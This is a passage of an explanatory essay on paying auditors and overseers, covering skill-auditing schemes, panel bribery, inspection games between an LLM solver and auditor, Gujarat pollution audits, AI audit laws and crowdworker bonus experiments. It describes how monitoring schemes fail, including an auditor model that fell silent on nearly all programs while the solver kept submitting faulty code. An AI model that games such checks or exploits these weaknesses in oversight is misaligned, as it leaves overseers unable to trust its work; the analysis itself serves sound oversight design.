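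Shen and colleagues also simulated 20 auditors over 600 rounds, five of whom voted in each round. Each auditor started with 100 credits. Auditors who were always right finished with 189 credits, and those who were right 80% of the time finished with 148. Malicious auditors who lied half the time fell to 35, and those who were right only 30% of the time lost all their credits.

However, this simulation paid every auditor as if they already had the maximum reputation. With rewards scaled by reputation, as SIGIL's rules require, an auditor who was always right would finish with about 145 credits, while one who was right 80% of the time would lose money and finish with about 80. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who votes in a quarter of the rounds needs to be right about 84% of the time to break even in the long run, without counting the effort of auditing.

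None of the simulated auditors was lazy, and no human auditor was paid in the tests of SIGIL's accuracy. In those tests, six automated tools each cast one vote on each of 1,079 real skills. Their combined votes were right 97.6% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the best single tool. Shen and colleagues caution that these figures don't directly estimate how accurate a working panel would be.

### Honest auditing as the only equilibrium

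Shen and colleagues claim that honest auditing is the unique Nash equilibrium of SIGIL. Their proof covers one developer and one auditor, and they assume that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. The consensus is then always right, so a truthful vote earns the reward and a false one loses twice the reference reward. They also assume that no bribe exceeds that loss. Truthful voting is plainly the auditor's best choice under these assumptions.

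The claim fails when the other auditors can also choose how to vote. Suppose five auditors with full reputations examine a malicious skill, and four of them will vote "safe" whatever it contains. The fifth gains 1 by voting "safe" and loses 2 by honestly voting "unsafe" (in multiples of the reference reward, ignoring fees). Everyone voting "safe" on everything is therefore also an equilibrium, leaving aside any later review. It pays each auditor as much as unanimous honest voting and saves them the effort of an audit, which the model leaves out. Everyone voting "unsafe" on everything is an equilibrium for the same reason.

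Later reviews can break the "safe" equilibrium, but only if they expose most malicious skills. Let q be the chance that a malicious skill is exposed. The fifth auditor expects 1 − 2q if they vote "safe" with the others. If they vote "unsafe" alone, they lose 2 at once and receive 40% of what the other four forfeit if the skill is exposed, so they expect −2 + 3.2q. Leaving aside changes in reputation, the honest vote pays better only if q is above about 58%.

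The auditor also has to examine the skill to find out that it is malicious. If one skill in twenty were malicious and reviews exposed 80% of those, examining every skill would raise the average pay per audit by only about 0.06 of the reference reward. Honest auditors earn even less when the panel splits. If three vote "safe" and two rightly vote "unsafe", the two each lose 2 and get back only 1.2 after a later review. Shen and colleagues recognise this shortfall and add a reputation bonus to offset it.

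Truthful voting remains an equilibrium in SIGIL if audits cost little enough, and a community that starts out honest may stay honest. The proof doesn't show how a community would become honest, or how it would recover if most auditors became lazy.

### The cost of paying people to agree with the majority

Both schemes rely on the old idea that people who have looked into a question will mostly agree. The political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall examine this idea formally in *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, published by a16z crypto. The publisher belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose funds invest in digital assets, and Hall advises blockchain projects, so neither is disinterested. However, readers can check the mathematical argument for themselves.

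Suppose a vote has two options, and everyone initially believes that the first is right with probability q, which is above one half. Research costs a voter k and always reveals the truth. If the other voters do the research, a voter who picks the first option without doing it will match the majority with probability q. The payment for a match must therefore be at least k/(1 − q) to make research worthwhile. This is the earlier formula for the lowest pay that secures care, in the case where careful work is always right.

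In the running example, where examining an output costs 0.50, the payment must be at least 2.50 if 80% of outputs are acceptable, 10 if 95% are, and 50 if 99% are. Like other fines, slashing can replace part of the payment if auditors can afford the stake.

In an example from the paper, a project has five voters and wants three votes, two of them informed, and q is 60%. The three voters' own costs come to $23, but the cheapest scheme that works pays them $71.50. Most of the difference arises because the project doesn't know each person's costs. Even if it could see who had done the research, it would have to pay $58.

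As with other payments for agreement, paying more doesn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody does the research. a16z crypto concludes that majority rewards and slashing are not the most promising approach, and suggests paying only people with a record of contributions or requiring participants to lock up a stake for a long time. These measures may keep out people who want quick money, but an established auditor can still approve everything. The peer scores described earlier, which subtract chance agreement, at least make approving everything unprofitable.

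### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Majority rewards also let a developer bribe a whole panel for less than it would cost to bribe one honest member. Suppose a developer wants five SIGIL auditors with equal, full reputations to approve a malicious skill. The developer promises each auditor 0.1 times the reference reward for voting "safe", plus another 3 times the reference reward if "safe" loses. The table shows what one auditor earns, ignoring later reviews.

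| Votes of the other four | Vote "unsafe" | Vote "safe" and take the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four vote "unsafe" | +1 | −2 + 3.1 = +1.1 |
| Two vote each way | +1 | +1.1 |
| Three or four vote "safe" | −2 | +1.1 |

Voting "safe" pays an auditor more whatever the others do. If all five auditors see this, "safe" wins, and the developer owes none of the large payments and pays only 0.5 in total, half the reward for one audit. Blockchain developers call this the *P + epsilon attack*. The developer must convince auditors that it can make the large payments, but a reserve of 6.2 is enough because at most two auditors can vote "safe" and lose.

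Commit-reveal voting offers little protection against the bribe. It hides votes until everyone has committed, but the bribe works whatever each auditor expects the others to do. When the votes become public, the developer can see who voted as agreed. A program on the blockchain could hold the money and pay it out automatically, so auditors wouldn't have to trust the developer.

SIGIL's assumption that a bribe is always smaller than the slash doesn't rule this out, because the developer promises 3.1, which is more than the slash of 2, but expects never to pay it. Raising the slash for votes against the consensus doesn't help either. The developer has to promise more, but a successful bribe costs the same as before, and an auditor who is alone in voting honestly loses more.

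A later review by people whom the developer can't bribe makes bribery more expensive. If exposure were certain, each auditor would need a bribe of about 2.2 to vote "safe" with the others, plus compensation for the lost reputation. The developer would then pay at least 11 in total instead of 0.5. That is only about twice the fee for submitting a skill to five auditors, so it would deter an attacker only if the malicious skill were worth very little.

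## When the overseen party reacts: inspection games, bribes and who pays the auditor

A developer who bribes a panel of auditors is reacting to how the scheme pays them. Most of the earlier calculations leave out such reactions. They show whether an overseer will look for flaws when the share of flawed outputs is fixed. But people and companies may cut corners more often when checks are rare, and overseers may check less often when there is little to find.

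Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*, and Melvin Dresher analysed one for arms control in 1962. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two language models, a *solver* that answers a question and an *auditor* that decides whether to send the answer for a full check. The solver gains from a persuasive wrong answer because training on human approval can reward answers that merely look right. The same arithmetic applies to a human auditor.

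### Why neither side settles on one course

Suppose the solver misbehaves with probability m. A check costs the auditor c. It earns a reward R if the solver misbehaved and brings a penalty f, for a false alarm, if the solver didn't. The auditor's expected gain from a check is

mR − (1 − m)f − c,

which is zero when

m = (c + f)/(R + f).

With a cost of 1, a false-alarm penalty of 1 and a catch reward of 9, the break-even rate of misconduct is 2/10, or 20%. The auditor does best to check every answer if misconduct is more common than that, and none if it is rarer.

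The solver gains v from misconduct and loses L if a check exposes it, where L includes the forfeited reward for a good answer and any punishment. If the auditor checks each answer with probability q, misconduct is profitable when v is greater than qL. With v = 2 and L = 10, it is profitable whenever the auditor checks fewer than 20% of answers.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the solver always behaves, the auditor stops checking, which makes misconduct profitable. If the solver then misbehaves, checking becomes profitable again, which gives the solver reason to stop. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. In the example, the solver misbehaves 20% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers.

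| | Misconduct | Answers checked | Misconduct that goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Solver's loss when caught doubles to 20 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Catch reward rises from 9 to 19 | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Cost of a check halves to 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 12% |

### Harsher penalties and fewer checks

In the second row of the table, doubling the solver's loss leaves misconduct at 20% and halves the number of checks, so slightly more misconduct escapes notice than before. The solver's rate of misconduct has to keep the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, so it depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. Under a harsher penalty, fewer checks are enough to keep the solver indifferent between misconduct and compliance, so the auditor checks less often. Agarwal and colleagues credit this "paradox of penalties" to work that George Tsebelis published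 in 1989 and 1990.

In the earlier formulas, by contrast, a larger fine deterred misconduct because the principal set the check rate in advance and kept to it. The paradox arises when the checker decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. It also depends on the players calculating well. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher punishment reduced inspection, but it also reduced offences more than the theory predicts. Higher penalties therefore deter some misconduct in practice, though a principal who raises them should expect checkers to inspect less.

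The principal can prevent this by planting errors. If it plants them in slightly more than 20% of the answers and pays the usual reward for catching them, the auditor in the example gains from checking even when the solver never misbehaves.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a different safeguard, *hidden random review*. The auditor reads each answer and flags those that look wrong. A more reliable judge then examines every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. The principal draws that random share only after the answers and flags are final. If the judge finds an error that the auditor didn't flag, both the solver and the auditor can lose.

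For example, suppose the auditor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The judge reviews every flagged answer and a random tenth of the rest, and condemns 90% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the right ones. The solver then loses L for about 66% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, so honesty is more profitable if L is more than about 1.6 times the gain from misconduct. If the auditor stops flagging altogether, these rates fall to 9% and 1%, and L has to be more than 12.5 times the gain. Random review therefore still gives the solver some reason to be honest when the auditor gives up, but much less than a working auditor would.

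### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the model by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open language model that writes code, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Standard tests showed whether the program worked.

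The researchers scored each outcome from the principal's point of view. A working program that passed without a false alarm was worth 1, a bug that the auditor caught 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. A separate program used these scores to choose the two models' rewards. In each of 80 rounds, it picked one of eight sets of rewards, let both models train with it and measured the principal's score. Over time, it increasingly favoured the sets that had scored well.

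Before training, the solver submitted a faulty program in 61.9% of attempts on 200 problems that were not in the training data. The table shows the rate after training.

| Training method | Faulty programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Rewards that changed during training | 28.6% |
| One of the eight sets, held fixed | 59.8% |
| Simple right-or-wrong rewards for both models | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

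Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all the problems, so it had partly learnt which problems it was likely to fail. On 400 harder problems from another benchmark, the changing rewards cut faulty programs to 56.8%, from 84.0% with right-or-wrong rewards. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and the principal's score was lower than with the untrained model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

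The run with fixed rewards comes closest to the inspection game. Midway through training, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of the programs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the solver had improved and left the auditor too little to find, but that doesn't fit well with the held-out problems, where about 60% of the solver's attempts were still faulty at the end. Given the fixed rewards, the auditor may instead have fallen silent because usable tests were hard to write. It earned 1 for exposing a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm, lost 2 for an unusable test, and lost nothing by staying silent about a faulty program. If a third of its tests were unusable, it would gain nothing on average, even if all the rest exposed bugs.

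Trained models also differ from the rational players in the theory, who switch as soon as another option becomes better. A model shifts gradually, as training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and it may never settle at the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues see this slowness as an opportunity. By changing the rewards often enough, the principal may be able to keep the models near a state where the solver behaves and the auditor rarely has to check, even though rational players would abandon it. The principal could hardly do this with human auditors, whose contracts would need rewriting every few days.

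The solver also had fewer choices than the theory assumes. A small model often writes faulty code because it can't do better, and it can avoid the error only by declining. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overconfidence than about deliberate misconduct, which a penalty might affect quite differently.

### Rewards for catching errors

In the inspection game, the reward for catching misconduct is what reduces it. A reward of 19 halves the misconduct rate to 10%, and larger rewards reduce it further. But if the judge makes mistakes, a reward for accusations also pays for some false ones.

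Suppose every answer is honest, and the judge wrongly upholds one accusation in ten. An auditor who challenges an honest answer expects 0.1R − 0.9f − c. With the false-alarm penalty f and the checking cost c both at 1, this is zero when the reward R is 19. Above that level, the auditor profits from challenging every answer. In the version of the model with an unreliable judge, the solver then always behaves and the auditor always checks in equilibrium. But the principal pays for a full check on every answer, and one honest answer in ten is still punished. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 10 would raise the threshold for R to 100, but it would also make the auditor more hesitant to act on well-founded suspicions.

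A catch reward also gives the auditor a reason to want errors to continue. At the starting values, an auditor who checks everything breaks even when 20% of answers are bad and makes a profit of 3 per answer when half are bad. The auditor gains nothing by telling the developer how to prevent a recurring fault, and loses future income if the developer fixes it.

The problem is worse if the overseen party learns how often the auditor checks. In the example, the solver always misbehaves when the auditor checks slightly fewer than 20% of answers, and stops when the auditor checks slightly more. Just below that threshold, the auditor catches a fifth of the offences at a profit of 8 each and earns about 1.60 per answer, while just above it the auditor finds nothing and loses 0.40. An auditor known for checking at a steady rate would therefore earn most by letting four offences in five pass, and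 a larger reward for each catch would make this more attractive. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2004 article on this danger, Luciano Andreozzi's *Rewarding policemen increases crime*.

A principal can avoid these side effects by also paying for correct approvals and spot-checking a sample of the auditor's reports.

### Auditors who depend on the party they audit

The overseen party can also react by rewarding the auditor for a lenient report. By the earlier formula, honesty is more profitable for the auditor only if the gain from a false report, g, is smaller than the check rate times the auditor's loss when a check exposes the false report.

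When the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, g can be large without any bribe. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of 50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five more years if the report is favourable. A harsh report puts 250,000 at risk. If one report in twenty is rechecked, honesty is more profitable only if the firm would lose more than 5 million on a bad recheck. Rechecking one report in five would lower this to 1.25 million. Leniency may also win the firm other contracts, because companies looking for an easy auditor will hear of it.

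Heavier penalties for the audited company also make bribery more likely, unless the auditor's own risk from accepting a bribe rises with them. A company that faces a large fine will pay more to avoid a bad report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change this arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimneys, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

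The system's formal safeguards were strong. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

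The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The money came from a central pool. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
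- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

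The next table shows how much the auditors' readings differed from the back-checks under each system, across all the pollutants in that round of visits.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Excess of readings just below the limit | 27 points | 8.5 points |
| Average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but it didn't remove all the invented figures. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the back-checks.

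Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. So the reform didn't work only by attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone can't explain the result either, because a firm could have spent the money on better audits everywhere.

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audits and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened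 closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

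### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant received the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. Auditors could take the higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the work.

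The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, as the plants cleaned up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and the estimate depends on how they model the earlier trend.

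The bonus alone can't explain why auditors became more truthful. The researchers estimated that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making up the figures. The gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who thought only of that year's fee would still have done better to invent the readings. Auditors had also become more truthful in the first year, when accuracy had no stated effect on pay. They probably feared losing future assignments or their certificate over a bad record, as in the earlier example where dismissal replaced a fine.

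A principal who copied the bonus schedule without a credible threat to end an auditor's work might get much weaker results. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who carry out the back-checks.

### Who chooses the auditors of AI developers

Lawmakers are starting to require audits of AI developers, and have so far concentrated on auditors' qualifications. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law, SB 315, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and build the most computing-intensive models (FMG Law, *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*).

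The law requires the developer itself to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets the law's definition, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including expertise in the safety of these models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

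The developer therefore selects its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The Gujarat auditors were also separate, certified firms, so that kind of independence doesn't guarantee an honest report. Requiring auditors to be competent doesn't set their fee, keep it from depending on their findings, or ensure that anyone repeats a sample of their tests. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists further rules on auditors' access and on reporting and publishing results. Publication could embarrass a lenient auditor, but only if an outsider can discover what the auditor missed.

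The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is about two days' income for a developer at the revenue threshold. Suppose a favourable report would spare a developer one such penalty, and someone rechecked one audit in five. The developer could profitably offer the auditor a bribe of up to $3 million, and the auditor would be sure to refuse only if it stood to lose more than $15 million when caught. Few audit firms could pay that much, so the threat would have to come mainly from the loss of future work.

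Illinois already has part of the system a central pool would need, because large developers must pay proportional fees towards the cost of administering the act. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, which would be close to the common fund proposed in the Tech Policy Press opinion piece.

California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for audits under state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the text as of March 2026, adds that the bill prohibits conflicts of interest and has the agency handle reports of misconduct. Under an earlier version described by LegiPlex, auditors would submit their detailed findings to the company they audit.

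Enrolment and a ban on conflicts of interest leave open who picks the auditor and who sets the fee. A complaints channel may also work against strict auditors, since companies have no reason to complain about lenient ones and outsiders seldom see enough to judge. Gujarat's regulator had similar powers to strike off auditors, but these had little effect until back-checks produced evidence against particular reports.

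A register of auditors matters only if some other law calls for audits. A California Assembly committee's analysis of another bill, SB 813, noted that California had not yet enacted such a requirement. SB 813 would create a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level based on existing law and a higher one based on emerging best practice. Detailed standards would make back-checks easier. In Gujarat, a second team could take a sample from the same pipe and measure the same chemical. Someone rechecking an AI audit would need access to the same version of the model and a test specific enough that two teams should get the same result.

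Random assignment would also need changes. An auditor may take months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. If only a few firms are qualified, each will audit the same developers repeatedly and may go easy on them in the hope of consulting work. A central pool would then need to bar its auditors from taking other paid work from developers they might audit.

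## How paid people respond to bonuses and penalties

The Gujarat experiment couldn't separate the effect of pay from the rest of the reform. That effect is easier to isolate in online labour markets, where researchers can give hundreds of people the same task, vary the payment at random and score the work against known answers. The formulas predict that people will make no effort for a flat fee but will work carefully if right reports pay enough more than wrong ones. In the experiments, people made some effort even for a flat fee, and bonuses often had little effect.

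### Early experiments on Mechanical Turk

Early results discouraged many researchers. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete more tasks but not to do them better (recounted in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), as the formulas predict.

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen financial and social incentives for people who analysed the content of websites. Four tied pay to performance, but the bonus was only $0.03 on top of $0.30. Of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers gave results clearly different from the control group's.

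*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, their effort and quality on the second task rose if its bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. People seem to judge a bonus against the last one they saw, so a principal who starts with a generous bonus and then cuts it may get worse work.

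### When bonuses improved the work

To explain these mixed results, Ho and colleagues inserted 20 typos into an article and asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to correct its spelling. The task paid $0.50. After accepting it, some people learnt that they would earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't.

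People who learnt that they would get the extra $1 whatever they did also found 1.3 more typos. However, the unconditional dollar cost $0.77 per additional typo, while the performance bonus, which fewer than half the workers earned, cost about $0.36.

In the formulas, an unconditional payment shouldn't improve quality at all. Ho and colleagues think it did because people on Mechanical Turk never regard their pay as certain. A *requester*, as the site calls an employer, can reject a piece of work, and the worker then gets nothing and a lower approval rating. When a task pays more, workers have more to lose from a rejection. Ho and colleagues write a worker's expected gain from work of quality q as

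p Pr(base|q) + b Pr(bonus|q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about how good the work must be to earn each payment.

In further experiments with the same task, pass marks of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, though the result for 25% fell just short of statistical significance. A pass mark of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. A bonus of $0.05 did little, while larger bonuses helped, but with diminishing returns. This could explain the earlier results, since Shaw and his co-authors offered a tiny bonus, and the 2013 study compared only bonuses of at least four times the base payment, with no group that received no bonus.

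The type of task mattered as well.

| Task | People | Effect of a $1 performance bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting typos | 1,000 | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 | More right answers than under any other payment, including a flat $1.50 | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No clear effect | No |
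| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear effect | No |

A bonus can improve accuracy only if more effort would improve it. People who transcribed handwriting were already 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed speech were only 75% accurate, but trying harder apparently didn't help them make out the words. In the formula for careful work, the gain in accuracy was close to zero, so no spread would have been large enough.

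Ho and colleagues suggest that a principal first run a small pilot with a flat fee to see whether people who take longer do better work. The pilot costs little, but it isn't conclusive because people who find a task difficult may also take longer, which would hide the benefit of extra effort.

### Bonuses for people who check AI output

Recent experiments on reviewing AI output have mostly found small effects or none. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right.

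People without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it on the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus didn't help people who saw search results and quotations from the AI either, and it didn't stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts. People without AI help did better with the bonus on sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but this result was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

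The bonus was large enough to notice. In an earlier round, raters were right about 75% of the time and judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, raising accuracy from 75% to 80% would have increased a rater's chance of reaching the pass mark from 38% to 62%. That would have been worth about a quarter of an hour's pay, which suggests that raters couldn't easily improve. The rule also rewarded slow work, because a rater with 75% accuracy who judged only six sentences would earn the bonus 53% of the time.

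In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves to control the errors. Everyone received £1.95, and half the participants could win another £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. The chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

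The prize was worth only about 7.5 pence per person on average, and Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. They also think many people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Training might have helped people catch more of the rule errors than a larger prize would have. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, so anyone running the pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend would have expected a weak response to the bonus. Slower people were somewhat more accurate, though, once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

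The same experiment tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer, and they rejected fewer answers than the others did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A principal who pays for corrections to planted errors should expect similar reluctance, because each correction takes more effort than an approval.

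### Paying people to think for themselves

A bonus for right answers rewards people as much for accepting good AI advice as for working out the answer themselves. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested paying extra for independent work. In their model, a bonus of c/a_h for each right answer that people reach themselves exactly covers the effort. In the running example this bonus is only 0.56, compared with 50 earlier, because the principal scores every item and is assumed to be able to tell who did the work.

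In one experiment, 180 people split into three groups had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the problem themselves. Maximum earnings from answers were the same in all three groups.

| | £0.06 for any right answer | £0.03, plus £0.03 for solving it oneself | £0.03, plus £0.06 for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure |
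|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed what people clicked much more than how often they were right. Some matches with the AI were probably genuine, since a person can independently reach the same answer, and people who solve more problems will match more often. But participants also wrote that they chose to solve problems where they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus.

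Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy and the general bonus reduced it. Both differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a t-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports values of 5 and 6. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, though the changes in reliance on the AI are far too large to be.

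*ChatBench* (2025) gives slightly more encouraging results from two pilot studies in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot. In 19 of 27 comparisons, average accuracy on maths questions was higher in the pilot that offered a small bonus. But the comparisons overlap, and the pilots may have differed in other ways. The researchers also worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers on Google or ChatGPT.

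### Effort and copying when checks are weak

Without checks, people do less than their best but often far more than they have to. In one version of the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, and there was one in the first few lines. A purely self-interested worker would have stopped after finding it. People with this guarantee and no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos on average than people without the guarantee. They must still have found several each, because nearly half the people in the bonus group passed a mark of up to 15.

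Copying from language models is harder to measure. The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues counted researchers who had noticed copying, so it doesn't show how many workers copied. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and others that found as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models when asked to summarise texts. This is an upper estimate for one writing task, and it may not apply to labelling, because clicking a label takes less effort than writing a summary.

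Even a little copying can make a payment scheme much more expensive. If reviewers in the running example can copy a chatbot that is right 88% of the time, careful work adds only two percentage points to accuracy. The spread must then rise from 50 to 250 when the principal checks one item in ten. If the chatbot is right more than 90% of the time, a bonus for right answers makes copying more profitable than careful work.

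### Risk and misunderstood rules

People who dislike risk value an uncertain payment at less than its average. With a bonus of 50 and one item in ten checked, a careful reviewer in the running example earns an average of 450 from 100 items. Suppose this reviewer would accept a guaranteed 400 instead, and that this discount of 50 is proportional to the variance of the pay. Careful work earns the bonus slightly more often than rubber-stamping, which makes the total pay more variable. The bonus therefore has to rise to about 56 to make careful work worthwhile.

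Fines have the opposite effect, because careful reviewers are fined less often and so face less risk. A fine of about 45 would be enough for the same reviewer, if the principal could collect it.

Reviewers also respond to the rules as they understand them, which may not be the rules the principal wrote. Ho and colleagues offered some workers $1 for finding at least 5 typos and others $1 for finding 25% of the typos that other workers found, a threshold that was also at most 5. The second group found 1.9 more typos, perhaps because they didn't know the total and aimed high to be safe. This change in wording had a larger effect than adding the $1 bonus did in the first experiment.

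The formula for careful work uses the check rate that reviewers believe. If they think the principal checks one item in twenty when it checks one in ten, the spread has to double from 50 to 100. Telling them the true rate should help, but more detail isn't always better. Danz and colleagues found that people reported probabilities less truthfully when they saw the exact incentives.

Reviewers may also find it hard to see how a reward depends on their work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes offering participants £6 if an AI that imitated how they checked answers became at least ten percentage points more accurate. The researchers planned to train the AI over the next month or two, so participants couldn't see while they worked whether extra care would earn them the bonus.

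### Penalties that seem unfair

Ho and colleagues describe a system on Mechanical Turk in which requesters decide whether to pay for the work they receive. They mention no review of rejections by anyone else. A wrongly rejected worker loses the fee and part of the reputation needed for future jobs, while the requester can keep the money.

*Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems in crowdsourcing, cites research which found that many requesters never reject even terrible work, because they don't want to deal with complaints. Fines that requesters never enforce won't deter careless reviewers who know this, but they may still put off careful reviewers who don't.

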